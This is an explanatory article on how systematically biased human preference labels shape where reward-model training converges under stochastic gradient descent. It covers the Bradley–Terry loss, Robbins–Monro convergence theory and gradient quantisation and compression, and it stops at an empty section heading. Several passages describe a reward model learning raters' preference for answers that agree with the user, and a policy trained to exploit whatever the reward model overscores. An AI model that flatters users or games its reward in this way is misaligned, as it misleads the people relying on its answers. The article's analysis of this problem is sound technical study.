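# How Systematically Biased Feedback Changes Where Reward-Model Training Converges

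## Reward models, stochastic gradient descent and two meanings of bias

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers fit the network to human judgements about which of two answers is better, then train the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time, and noted that little public work had gone into its flaws.

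The fitting uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an algorithm that adjusts the network slightly after each small batch of judgements. Any one adjustment may be wrong, but theorems dating back to 1951 show that the sequence still converges, provided that the adjustments are correct on average. Some of the mistakes that human raters make are random slips, which cancel out over many judgements. Others are biased in one direction, as when raters prefer answers that agree with them. SGD still converges when the judgements are biased, but the resulting reward model has learned the bias.

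### From a rater's choice to a score

A language model writes two answers to a prompt, such as a question about a medicine, and a rater picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

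Raters often compare two answers on a scale with more than two options, such as a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Developers commonly record only which answer the rater preferred, called the preference label, and discard the strength of the preference. The preferred answer can still be false if the rater thought the other one was worse.

The reward model usually starts as a language model too. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with what Lambert calls a linear head, which outputs a single number, a weighted sum over the network's last internal representation of the text. The model's score for answer y to prompt x is r_θ(x, y), where θ stands for all the network's adjustable parameters.

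Raters take no part in the last step. The policy (the usual name for the language model under training) writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the standard objective as the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, describes a training run without this penalty, in which the score of a 72-billion-parameter reward model served as the reward. With or without the penalty, training favours whatever raises the score, including features of an answer that the reward model scores too highly by mistake.

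### The Bradley–Terry loss and its gradient

Learning from comparisons requires a rule that turns two scores into a probability of choice. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one. It gives every item a positive strength p and assumes that a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Put p = e^r, so that scores can take either sign, and the fraction becomes

P(rater chooses y₁) = σ(Δ_θ), where Δ_θ = r_θ(x, y₁) − r_θ(x, y₂) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

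Here y₁ and y₂ are the two answers and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a score has no meaning on its own.

The rule is a simplification because it forces preferences into a single ranking, whereas Raheja and Pochhi note that real raters sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the rule as a local approximation to a complicated process, justified by the simple loss it yields.

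That loss is as follows. Let y without a subscript be the label: 1 if the rater chose the first answer, 0 if the rater chose the second. The loss on the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

ℓ(θ) = −y log σ(Δ_θ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(Δ_θ)).

Lambert first sorts each pair into chosen and rejected, then writes the loss as −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This is the same quantity because 1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ). It is logistic regression on score differences.

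The gradient takes two lines. Since the derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), the term −log σ(Δ) has derivative σ(Δ) − 1, and the term −log(1 − σ(Δ)) has derivative σ(Δ). The expression σ(Δ) − y covers both cases, and the chain rule gives

∇ℓ(θ) = (σ(Δ_θ) − y) ∇Δ_θ.

The bracket is the predicted probability minus the observed outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this factor vanishes once the model is confident of the rater's choice. Its size is 0.5 when the scores are equal and climbs towards 1 when the model confidently favours the answer that the rater rejected, so the paper is slightly off in adding that the factor is largest for pairs with similar scores. Surprising labels therefore move the parameters most, whether the surprise comes from a bad model or a bad label.

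### The linear reward model, and one step of SGD

The algebra is easiest to follow in the linear reward model. Describe each answer by a list of features f(x, y) and let the score be the weighted sum θ·f(x, y). Then

Δ_θ = θ·φ, with φ = f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂),

and since ∇Δ_θ = φ, the gradient on one pair is (σ(θ·φ) − y)φ. This is less of a toy than it sounds. If a developer froze everything in the network except the linear head, the result would be exactly this model, with the last internal representation as the features. In ordinary training the features change as well. The linear model has another convenience: its loss is convex, because the second derivative σ(1 − σ)φφᵀ is never negative, so SGD cannot get stuck in a false valley.

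SGD subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, θ ← θ − α∇ℓ(θ). The factor α is the step size, which machine-learning researchers often call the learning rate (Weissmann, 2026, *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*).

To illustrate one step, suppose there are two features, accuracy and agreement with the user's stated opinion. The first answer is accurate and contradicts the user, so its features are (1, 0). The second is inaccurate and agrees, so its features are (0, 1). Then φ = (1, −1). If the current weights are θ = (0.5, 0.2), then Δ_θ = 0.3, and the model predicts that the rater will choose the accurate answer with probability σ(0.3) = 0.574.

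Suppose the rater picks the agreeable answer, so y = 0. The gradient is 0.574 × (1, −1), and with α = 0.1 the new weights are (0.443, 0.257). This update lowers the weight on accuracy, raises the weight on agreement, and reduces the predicted probability for the accurate answer to 0.546. If the rater had picked the accurate answer, the factor would have been 0.574 − 1 = −0.426 and the weights would have moved the other way, to (0.543, 0.157).

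In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a minibatch, a small random group of pairs. A step can still make the loss worse, but *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that the parameters can reach a minimiser if the step direction is downhill in expectation.

Recent recipes for reward models use AdamW, a variant of SGD. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, divides the first by the square root of the second, and shrinks the weights a little at every step. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports AdamW with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, minibatches of 256 and 82,000 preference pairs. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) reports AdamW with the same learning rate, minibatches of 128 and up to 155,577 pairs from users of Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots.

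Both teams went through the data once per training run, which Lambert describes as the most common practice and a guard against overfitting. The runs were therefore short, with about 320 updates for the first team and 1,200 for the second. AdamW's division makes each step a nonlinear function of the gradient, so theorems about plain SGD do not apply to it exactly as stated. But the labels affect AdamW only through the same minibatch gradients that SGD uses, and biased raters first cause problems in those gradients.

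### One gradient, two losses

How often would a rater choose the first answer of a given pair over the second? Raters differ, and the same rater may waver, so the answer is a probability. Let P̃ be that probability for the raters whose labels the developer actually collected. Let P* be the probability for an error-free rater, meaning one who judges by exactly the standard that the developer has in mind. Each of them defines an average loss over prompts and pairs of answers. The training loss is

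L̃(θ) = E[−P̃ log σ(Δ_θ) − (1 − P̃) log(1 − σ(Δ_θ))],

and the intended loss L*(θ) is the same expression with P* in place of P̃.

Nobody can compute the intended loss L*, because P* is unknown. The closest practical substitute is the average loss on a smaller set of labels that the developer trusts more. Driss and colleagues set aside 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or automatic correctness checks, and used the average loss on them as a target separate from the training loss. Trusted labels also contain errors, so such a target only approximates L*.

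This pair of losses is easy to confuse with the older pair of expected and empirical risk. Textbooks, Weissmann among them, define expected risk as the average loss over the whole data distribution and empirical risk as the average over the sample in hand. More data narrows the gap between the two. For a fixed predictor and a sample of n, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* bounds the gap in error rate by √(log(2/η)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − η. With 82,000 pairs and η = 0.05, the bound is about half a percentage point. (Bounds that also cover a predictor chosen by looking at the data are looser.) But both risks refer to P̃, the distribution that the labels came from, so a developer could make the gap negligible by collecting more pairs and still be no closer to P*.

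Casper and colleagues model feedback as a function of the rater, the example and random noise. Averaging over many labels removes the noise, but the result still depends on the rater.

Now for the word "unbiased". An estimate of a gradient is unbiased for a loss if its average equals the gradient of that loss. Such estimates are cheap to get. As *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) explains, it is enough to draw one example from a distribution D and compute the gradient of the loss on it; the average over draws is the gradient of the expected loss under D. The letter D is easy to skip over, and for reward models it matters a great deal. The collected labels follow P̃, so the average minibatch gradient is E[(σ(Δ_θ) − P̃)∇Δ_θ], which is exactly ∇L̃(θ). A single pass through the data keeps this clean, since every minibatch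 then consists of fresh draws. Measured against the intended loss, the same minibatch has a gradient bias,

b(θ) = (average gradient estimate) − ∇L*(θ),

and in general b(θ) is not zero.

In the earlier pair, the model predicts a probability of 0.574 that the accurate answer is chosen. Suppose an error-free rater would choose that answer 80% of the time, while the actual raters, who favor answers that agree with the user, choose it 50% of the time. The gradient of the intended loss on this pair is (0.574 − 0.8)φ = −0.226φ, and a step against it raises the weight on accuracy. The average gradient from the collected labels is (0.574 − 0.5)φ = 0.074φ, and a step against it lowers that weight. The gradient bias is the difference, 0.3φ. Doubling the minibatch size halves the variance of the gradient estimate but does not change its bias.

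"Bias" has two meanings here. A psychologist calls a rater biased when the rater's judgement leans one way, while a statistician calls an estimate biased when its average differs from a stated target. Labels from raters who are badly biased in the psychologist's sense can still produce gradients that are unbiased in the statistician's sense, as long as the target is the gradient of the training loss. The claim that SGD uses unbiased gradients is therefore incomplete without a specified loss.

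The limit point is the parameter value, or set of values, that the SGD iterates tend towards. In the linear model it is a single value if the pairs are varied enough to determine every weight and the raters' choices are not perfectly predictable. For a large network a set is more realistic, because shifting every score by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged and because many parameter settings produce identical scores. The limit point is also an idealisation for runs as short as those above. After 320 updates a reward model may still be some way from it, and the limit point then describes the direction of training better than it describes the final parameters.

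## Convergence when each step is unbiased, from 1951

The theorem behind SGD comes from *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), which describes an experimenter who sets a level x and observes a random response y with average M(x). The experimenter knows only that M never falls as x rises, and wants to find the level x* at which the average response equals a target τ. In one of the paper's examples, the response is a yes or a no, as in a bioassay where a researcher gives a dose and sees whether the subject reacts. The researcher would set τ = 0.5 to find the dose at which half of all subjects react.

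Their procedure changes the level after every response:

x_{n+1} = x_n + α_n(τ − y_n),

where α_n is the size of step n. With τ = 0.5, a reaction (y = 1) lowers the next dose by 0.5α_n, and no reaction raises it by the same amount. At a dose to which 70% of subjects react, the average move is −0.2α_n, so the dose tends to fall even though 30% of the individual moves go up.

SGD is the same procedure with a parameter in place of the dose and a gradient estimate in place of the response. Its target is an average gradient of zero. A linear reward model with one weight and bounded features meets the conditions of the 1951 theorem if some weight reaches that target, because its average gradient, E[(σ(θφ) − P̃)φ], increases with θ and no single gradient exceeds |φ| in magnitude.

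### Why the steps must shrink, but not too fast

The theorem places two conditions on the step sizes:

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞.

Robbins and Monro wrote the first of these conditions in a different but equivalent form. The sequence α_n = 1/n meets both, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and the squares of its terms add up to π²/6, about 1.64.

The step sizes must add up to infinity because the starting point may be far from the answer. With α_n = 1/n², all the steps together could move the level by at most 1.64 times the largest possible value of |τ − y|, so an experimenter who started further away than that would never reach x*. The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum because each step also adds noise. The variance of the noise from step n is proportional to α_n², so the total variance still to come after step n shrinks to zero only if that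 sum is finite. A constant step size breaks this condition, and the level then fluctuates around x* forever.

Estimating an average is a familiar special case. The update x_{n+1} = x_n + (1/n)(y_n − x_n) gives exactly the running mean of the observations.

The proof tracks the average squared distance from the answer, b_n = E(x_n − x*)². Squaring the update and averaging gives

b_{n+1} = b_n − 2α_n E[(x_n − x*)(M(x_n) − τ)] + α_n² E(y_n − τ)².

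The middle term contains the average response M(x_n) instead of the random response y_n, and this substitution requires unbiasedness. The product in that term is never negative, because M is above the target to the right of x* and below it to the left, so the term can only reduce the distance. The last term adds a finite total over all steps because of the condition on the squares, so b_n converges. Its limit must be zero, because otherwise the middle terms would add up to infinity and make b_n negative, which is impossible for a squared distance.

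Robbins and Monro assumed one dimension, bounded responses and a monotone M, restrictions they called "severe". They made no claim about efficiency. Chung (1954), in *On a Stochastic Approximation Method*, worked out the size of the remaining error for suitable step sizes and showed that the rescaled error approaches a normal distribution.

### SGD as a noisy differential equation

A reward model has far more than one parameter, and "above the target to the right" means nothing in a million dimensions. Researchers since 1977 have instead compared the iterates with the path that they would follow without noise. Let F be the loss whose gradient the estimates match on average, and let ξ_n be the noise, the estimate at step n minus its average. Rearranging the SGD update gives

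(θ_{n+1} − θ_n)/α_n = −∇F(θ_n) − ξ_n.

If we treat α_n as a short interval of time, the left side is a rate of change. Dropping the noise and shrinking the intervals gives the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇F(θ), which describes a point sliding downhill. The two step-size conditions ensure that the total time after n steps, α₁ + … + α_n (roughly log n when α_n = 1/n), grows without bound, and that the noise over any fixed length of time tends to zero as n grows.

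The point stops moving where ∇F(θ) = 0. These rest points, or critical points, are the candidate limit points of SGD and include maxima and saddles as well as minima. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes two heuristics: the random process should roughly follow the equation's trajectories, and it should end up on stable trajectories but not unstable ones. Both have since been proved under suitable assumptions. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) used results from *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) to show that bounded iterates converge to a connected set of critical points on which the loss is constant. It also showed that, with probability 1, SGD avoids strict saddles, which are critical points from which the loss curves downwards in at least one direction.

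According to the survey, other stochastic-approximation processes can cycle forever instead of settling. SGD avoids this because the loss falls along any trajectory of its equation (dF/dt = −‖∇F‖²) until the gradient is zero, so the path can never return to an earlier point.

The equation depends on the labels only through the average gradient, which is ∇L̃ for the collected labels. The candidates are therefore the critical points of the training loss L̃. The intended loss L* does not appear in the equation.

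### The descent lemma

The differential equation describes where SGD ends up but not how long it takes. For that, the standard tool is a bound on the effect of one step. It assumes that F is smooth, meaning that its gradient cannot change faster than some constant β times the distance moved. A smooth loss satisfies

F(θ′) ≤ F(θ) + ∇F(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

Now take one SGD step, θ′ = θ − α(∇F + ξ), and multiply out:

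F(θ′) ≤ F(θ) − α(1 − βα/2)‖∇F‖² − α(1 − βα)∇F·ξ + (βα²/2)‖ξ‖².

The third term is the cross term between gradient and noise. On any particular step it may help or hurt. But ∇F(θ) is a fixed vector once θ is known, and the noise averages to zero whatever happened on earlier steps, so the average of ∇F·ξ is zero too. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, used exactly this cancellation. If s² is an upper limit on the noise variance E‖ξ‖², what remains is

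E[F(θ′)] ≤ F(θ) − α(1 − βα/2)‖∇F‖² + βα²s²/2.

This is the descent lemma for unbiased gradients. The useful term is proportional to the step size α and the harmful one to α², so a small enough step reduces the loss on average wherever the gradient is not zero. If the noise had a non-zero average b, the cross term would leave a multiple of ∇F·b, and the theory of biased gradients starts from this extra term.

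For example, the pair of answers from the previous section had φ = (1, −1). The model predicted a probability of 0.574 for the accurate answer, and the raters chose that answer half the time. If this pair is the whole dataset, ‖∇F‖² is about 0.011, the noise variance is 0.5 and β is 0.5. At α = 0.1, the useful term is 0.00108 and the harmful one is 0.00125, so the lemma does not guarantee an average improvement. At α = 0.01, the useful term is 0.00011, almost nine times the harmful term of 0.0000125.

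### Rates for three kinds of loss

How quickly these improvements add up depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if no straight line between two points on its graph passes below the graph. It is strongly convex if it also curves upwards everywhere by at least some constant μ. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (Chen and Luss, 2018) gives the standard convergence rates for unbiased gradients after T steps as 1/T for strongly convex losses (ignoring a logarithm in some versions) and 1/√T for convex ones.

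| Loss | What shrinks | Order after T steps | Extra steps for a tenfold smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Expected loss above the minimum | 1/T | 10 times |
| Convex | Expected loss above the minimum | 1/√T | 100 times |
| Smooth, non-convex | Expected gradient norm | 1/T^(1/4) | 10,000 times |

Strong convexity helps because it ties the gradient to the remaining error: ‖∇F‖² is at least 2μ times the gap between F(θ) and its minimum. Put this into the descent lemma, write e_k for the expected gap before step k, and keep α at or below 1/β. Then

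e_{k+1} ≤ (1 − αμ)e_k + βα²s²/2.

With a fixed step size, the gap shrinks geometrically at first and then stalls at or below αβs²/(2μ). Halving α halves this bound, so it is not an error floor, which no smaller step size would remove. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* describes the common practice of running at a fixed step size until progress stalls, then cutting it and continuing. Each halving of the step size requires about twice as many steps as the last, so the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/T overall. A smooth schedule of α_k = 2/(μk), started late enough to keep the steps small, achieves the same rate, with a gap of about 2βs²/(μ²k) once the effect of the starting point has faded.

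However, the schedule requires μ, which nobody knows in advance, and with a poor estimate, convergence in the limit can be of little practical use. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* recounts a one-variable example in which an overestimate of μ makes the steps so short that the parameter is still more than 0.01 from the solution after a billion steps.

For a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, Ghadimi and Lan bounded the expected gap by tracking the distance to a minimiser instead of the loss. If the starting distance is R and the fixed step size α is at most 1/β, the expected gap at an iterate picked at random from a run of T steps is at most R²/(Tα) + αs². Setting α = R/(s√T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of 2Rs/√T.

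Neural networks have non-convex losses, and there the guarantee concerns the gradient only. Let D be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Adding up the descent lemma over T steps gives

average of E‖∇F‖² ≤ 2D/(Tα) + αβs².

The best fixed α makes the right side 2√(2Dβs²/T). Setting this equal to ε² gives T = 8Dβs²/ε⁴, so the number of gradient queries needed for a gradient norm of ε grows as ε⁻⁴. Ghadimi and Lan write this rate as ε⁻² because their ε limits the squared norm. They too return a randomly chosen iterate, because one cannot identify the iterate with the smallest true gradient from noisy gradients alone.

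Arjevani, Foster and colleagues proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2019) that no algorithm can improve on SGD in the worst case by more than a constant factor. They built a loss in which an algorithm has to find about Dβ/ε² coordinates, one after another, before the gradient becomes small. They then put all the noise on the next coordinate to be found, so that a query reveals it with a probability of only about ε²/s². The algorithm therefore needs about s²/ε² queries per coordinate and Dβs²/ε⁴ in total, the same order as SGD.

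If gradient estimates based on the same random draw also stay close together at nearby parameter values, algorithms that query two points per draw need only about ε⁻³ queries, which Arjevani and colleagues showed is also optimal. These algorithms still look for near-stationary points of the same loss, so they don't help if that loss was badly chosen.

A near-stationary point can also be a poor place to stop, since it may lie near a saddle, on a plateau or in a shallow valley well above the global minimum. Researchers settle for near-stationary points because, as Arjevani and colleagues note, finding an approximate global minimum of a general non-convex function is intractable, and so is testing whether a point is a local minimum.

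The ε⁻⁴ figure depends on the noise variance staying below a fixed limit everywhere. In *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance*, Fazla, Kaya and colleagues (2026) let the variance grow with the squared distance from the starting point, which they consider more realistic for deep networks. The worst-case figure then rises to ε⁻⁶, because the algorithm may have to move far from its starting point and solve the hard part of the problem where the noise is greatest.

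### Noise costs time and leaves the limit point alone

Adding a random vector with an average of zero, uncorrelated with the existing noise, to every gradient estimate does not change the average gradient, so the differential equation and its rest points stay the same. Only s² changes in the bounds. In the leading term of all three rates, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to s², so doubling the variance roughly doubles the length of the run.

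Averaging, by contrast, reduces the noise. The average of n independent noise vectors, (ξ₁ + … + ξ_n)/n, has a mean squared length of s²/n, because the products of different vectors average to zero, leaving n terms of size s²/n². Robbins and Monro's 1951 method allowed an experimenter to take r observations at each level, use their mean, and still converge to the same answer.

Minibatches are the modern version, and in theory they save little computation. A minibatch of n pairs at step size α reaches about the same accuracy as single pairs at step size α/n, which take n times as many steps, each needing 1/n of the computation. A developer also cannot raise the step size in proportion to the minibatch size, because the smoothness of the loss limits it to about 1/β however little noise the gradient has. According to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, the practical gain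 comes mostly from hardware that processes many examples in parallel.

Repeated labels work in the same way. If nine independent raters judge the pair above and the developer averages their votes, the variance of the label falls from 0.25 to 0.028. Its mean stays at 0.5 because such raters choose the accurate answer half the time.

### The linear reward model

The linear reward model satisfies most of these assumptions. Differentiating its average gradient, E[(σ(θ·φ) − P̃)φ], gives the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian:

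H(θ) = E[σ(θ·φ)(1 − σ(θ·φ))φφᵀ].

This curvature is never negative, so the loss is convex. Since σ(1 − σ) is at most 1/4, the loss is also smooth, with β no larger than E‖φ‖²/4. No single gradient is longer than ‖φ‖, so if the features are bounded, the noise is bounded too, and the problem that Fazla and colleagues studied does not arise.

The Hessian does not contain the choice probabilities P̃, so at a given θ the curvature depends on the pairs that developers show to raters and not on the answers that raters pick. The loss is therefore just as convex and smooth with labels from badly biased raters as with labels from perfect ones, and every guarantee that rests on these properties holds for both. A developer who monitors the optimisation has no reason to expect signs of trouble when the labels are biased.

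The loss has zero curvature in any direction that does not affect score differences. If the pair with φ = (1, −1) were the whole dataset, adding the same amount to both weights would not change the score difference. SGD would move only along (1, −1), so the two weights, which started at 0.5 and 0.2, would always add up to 0.7. With labels split evenly, the loss would be lowest at every point on the line where the weights are equal. SGD would tend towards (0.35, 0.35) from this start, and towards a different point on the line from a start with a different sum.

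Curvature also decreases as scores move apart. The factor σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, 0.197 at a difference of 1, 0.045 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10. No constant μ works everywhere, so the loss is convex but not strongly convex, and only the slower rate of 1/√T applies over the whole parameter space. Users of logistic regression often add a penalty such as (λ/2)‖θ‖², which makes the loss strongly convex with μ at least λ but also moves its minimiser closer to zero.

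The convex guarantee also requires that a minimiser exists. Suppose some θ₀ gives the chosen answer a higher score in every pair. Multiplying θ₀ by t > 1 widens the chosen answer's lead and lowers the loss on every pair. For a pair with a lead of 1, the loss is 0.313 at t = 1, 0.049 at t = 3 and 0.00005 at t = 10. The total loss approaches zero as t grows but is positive at every finite θ, so there is no finite minimiser. The distance R in the convex bound is then infinite, the weights have no limit point, and the scores on these pairs keep growing.

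This can happen on real data. If a dataset has no more pairs than features and the vectors φ are linearly independent, then for any set of labels, including mistaken ones, some θ fits them all. Disagreement among raters prevents this in the expected loss. When each answer in every pair has some chance of being chosen, a large enough lead in either direction raises the expected loss, so a finite minimiser exists. A single pass over fresh pairs follows this expected loss, but repeated passes over a small dataset follow the average loss on that sample, which may have no finite minimiser.

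## Quantised and private gradients: which perturbations average out

Zero-mean noise makes an SGD run take longer but doesn't change its limit point. Engineers rely on this when they round gradients to a few bits, so that chips can multiply them and machines can exchange them faster, or add random noise, so that nobody can recover a training example from the finished model. Some of these alterations average to zero, but others shift the average gradient and can move the limit point even if every label is correct.

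### Rounding to the nearest value, and rounding at random

Suppose a chip can store only whole numbers, and one component of a gradient is 0.3. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 0 every time. Stochastic rounding gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, so its mean is 0.3 and its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

For a single component of 0.3, rounding to the nearest level is more accurate than stochastic rounding, with a squared error of 0.09 compared with an average of 0.21. Over many steps, stochastic rounding is more accurate. The true sum of 10,000 such components is 3,000. Rounding to the nearest level gives 0, while stochastic rounding gives 3,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 46.

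Stochastic rounding takes a value z between neighbouring storable values q⁻ and q⁺ and rounds it up with probability (z − q⁻)/(q⁺ − q⁻), and otherwise down, so the mean is exactly z. Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision*, tested it on a network that recognises handwritten digits, storing weights, updates and intermediate results as 16-bit numbers. With 14 of the 16 bits after the binary point, stochastic rounding and rounding to the nearest both matched ordinary 32-bit training. With fewer, rounding to the nearest hurt learning because it turned most weight updates into zero, while stochastic rounding still worked with 8. In a second, convolutional network, rounding to the nearest failed to converge, while stochastic rounding reached a test error of 0.83%, against 0.77% for 32-bit training.

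The same thing would happen to the linear reward model. In the earlier example, one label changed each weight by 0.574α, which is 0.000574 when α = 0.001. If the weights have 8 bits after the binary point, the smallest change is 1/256, or about 0.0039. With rounding to the nearest value, the weights never move, however many such labels arrive. Stochastic rounding moves a weight by 1/256 about once in seven steps, so the average change per step is still 0.000574.

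Random rounding can be biased when it uses few random bits. Designers would like to use few because generating them takes extra hardware, but *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits* (Fitzgibbon and Felix, 2025) found that natural ways of doing so introduce bias. With two random bits, one such method adds 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 to the fractional part and rounds up if the total reaches 1. A fractional part of 0.2 therefore never rounds up, and the average over all fractional parts is too low by an eighth of a grid step. Adding an extra eighth removes this average error. In a small language model with 8-bit weights and three random bits, training stalled with rounding to the nearest, diverged with the biased random method, and converged with the corrected methods. Training with the biased method also diverged in a larger test with 350 million parameters.

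Errors can also have a mean of zero and still fail to cancel within a step. *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (2026) points out that the usual analyses assume a separate random draw for each value, which is false if several values share a draw. If a hundred components of 0.3 are rounded to 0 or 1 with separate draws, their sum has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 4.6. With one shared draw, they all round the same way, so the sum is either 0 or 100. The mean is still 30, so the limit point does not change, but the standard deviation is ten times larger.

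### Sending gradients between machines

In a large training run, many machines hold copies of the model, compute gradients on different data and send them to one another. Sending the gradients can take longer than computing them. *QSGD* (Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues, 2016) reduces the amount of data sent by using a form of stochastic rounding. Each machine sends the length of its gradient g as a 32-bit number. For each component, it also sends a sign and one of N + 1 evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1, chosen at random so that the reconstructed component equals the original on average.

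For example, g = (3, 4) has length 5, and its components are 0.6 and 0.8 of that length. With N = 1, the only levels are 0 and 1. The machine sends the first component as 5 with probability 0.6 and the second as 5 with probability 0.8, and otherwise sends 0. The means equal the true components, 3 and 4, and the total variance is 25 × (0.24 + 0.16) = 10. With N = 4, the variance falls to 0.625, but each component takes more bits.

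For a gradient with d components, Alistarh and colleagues proved that

E[Q(g)] = g and E‖Q(g) − g‖² ≤ min(d/N², √d/N)‖g‖²,

where Q(g) is the rounded gradient. With N near √d, each component needs about 2.8 bits instead of 32, and the run needs at most twice as many steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of about 5.7. In one experiment, 16 graphics processors trained an image classifier to full accuracy 1.8 times faster than with full-precision gradients. No cleverer scheme can escape the trade-off between bits and variance altogether, because it follows from known lower bounds on communication.

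QSGD therefore preserves the average gradient. In the pair discussed earlier, biased labels gave that average the wrong sign, and QSGD does not correct it.

Sign compression, a cruder method, sends one bit per component to record whether it is positive or negative, which makes it biased. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the gradient is +4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The mean gradient is +0.25, so the parameter should fall. But the mean sign is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so SGD on signs raises the parameter on average, moving uphill at any fixed step size.

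They also proved a more general failure that covers some linear reward models. Suppose one answer in every pair is more accurate and the other more agreeable, so that every φ has the same pattern of signs, up to a reversal. With one pair per step, the sign of the gradient is then always (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the sum of the two weights never changes. If the pairs differ enough to give the loss a single minimiser, and its weights have a different sum from the starting weights, training cannot reach it with any schedule of step sizes.

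Sign compression does converge under more favourable conditions, such as Gaussian noise or very large minibatches. This matters for reward models because recent recipes use AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that Adam behaves much like sign compression with a running average of past gradients. The minibatches in those recipes make the gradient noise smaller and more symmetric than in the one-dimensional example, but do not remove the bias.

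Top-k selection keeps the k largest of a gradient's d components and sets the rest to zero. When the gradient is exact, the discarded part holds at most a fraction 1 − k/d of its squared length. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) classifies this as a purely relative bias (m is at most 1 − k/d, and ζ² is zero). The bias shrinks with the gradient, so gradient descent with top-k still reaches a point of zero gradient, but more slowly.

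Random gradients are harder for top-1 selection to handle. Suppose the first component is +2.5 or −2.5 with equal probability and the second is always 1. Top-1 selection always sends the first component, which is only noise, and so discards all the useful information, which is in the second.

### Error feedback

The remedy is for each machine to remember what it has not yet sent. Karimireddy and colleagues analysed the following procedure for any compressor C:

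1. Compute a gradient g and form p = αg + e, where e is the residual from earlier steps (zero at the start).
2. Compress p and update the parameters with the result: θ ← θ − C(p).
3. Store the part that was lost: e ← p − C(p).

Here are four steps of top-1 selection on the gradients just described, with α = 1.

| Step | Gradient | Gradient plus residual | Sent | New residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
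| 1 | (2.5, 1) | (2.5, 1) | (2.5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (−2.5, 1) | (−2.5, 2) | (−2.5, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (2.5, 1) | (2.5, 3) | (0, 3) | (2.5, 0) |
| 4 | (−2.5, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The four gradients add up to (0, 4), and so do the four messages. The second component arrived late, but all of it arrived.

The proof follows the shifted parameters θ − e. Substituting the three steps shows that each iteration changes θ − e by exactly −αg. This is an ordinary SGD step, except that the machine computes g at θ instead of at θ − e, which matters little as long as e is small. If the compressor always keeps at least a fraction q of the squared length, and the mean squared length of g is at most G², then the mean squared length of e is at most 4(1 − q)α²G²/q². A smaller step size α shrinks e, so compression leaves no error floor.

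Error feedback also leaves the leading term of the convergence rate unchanged. Compression adds an extra term, which becomes negligible after roughly 1/q² steps, where q is the fraction of its input's squared length that the compressor keeps. If it keeps 1%, that takes roughly 10,000 steps. In Karimireddy and colleagues' image classification experiments, sign compression with error feedback matched SGD's accuracy with about one sixty-fourth of the communication.

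Error feedback works because the machine has both the correct vector p and the compressed vector C(p), so it can compute and store the residual p − C(p). With biased raters, the correct vector is unknown, so this residual can't be computed.

### Training language models in 8 and 4 bits

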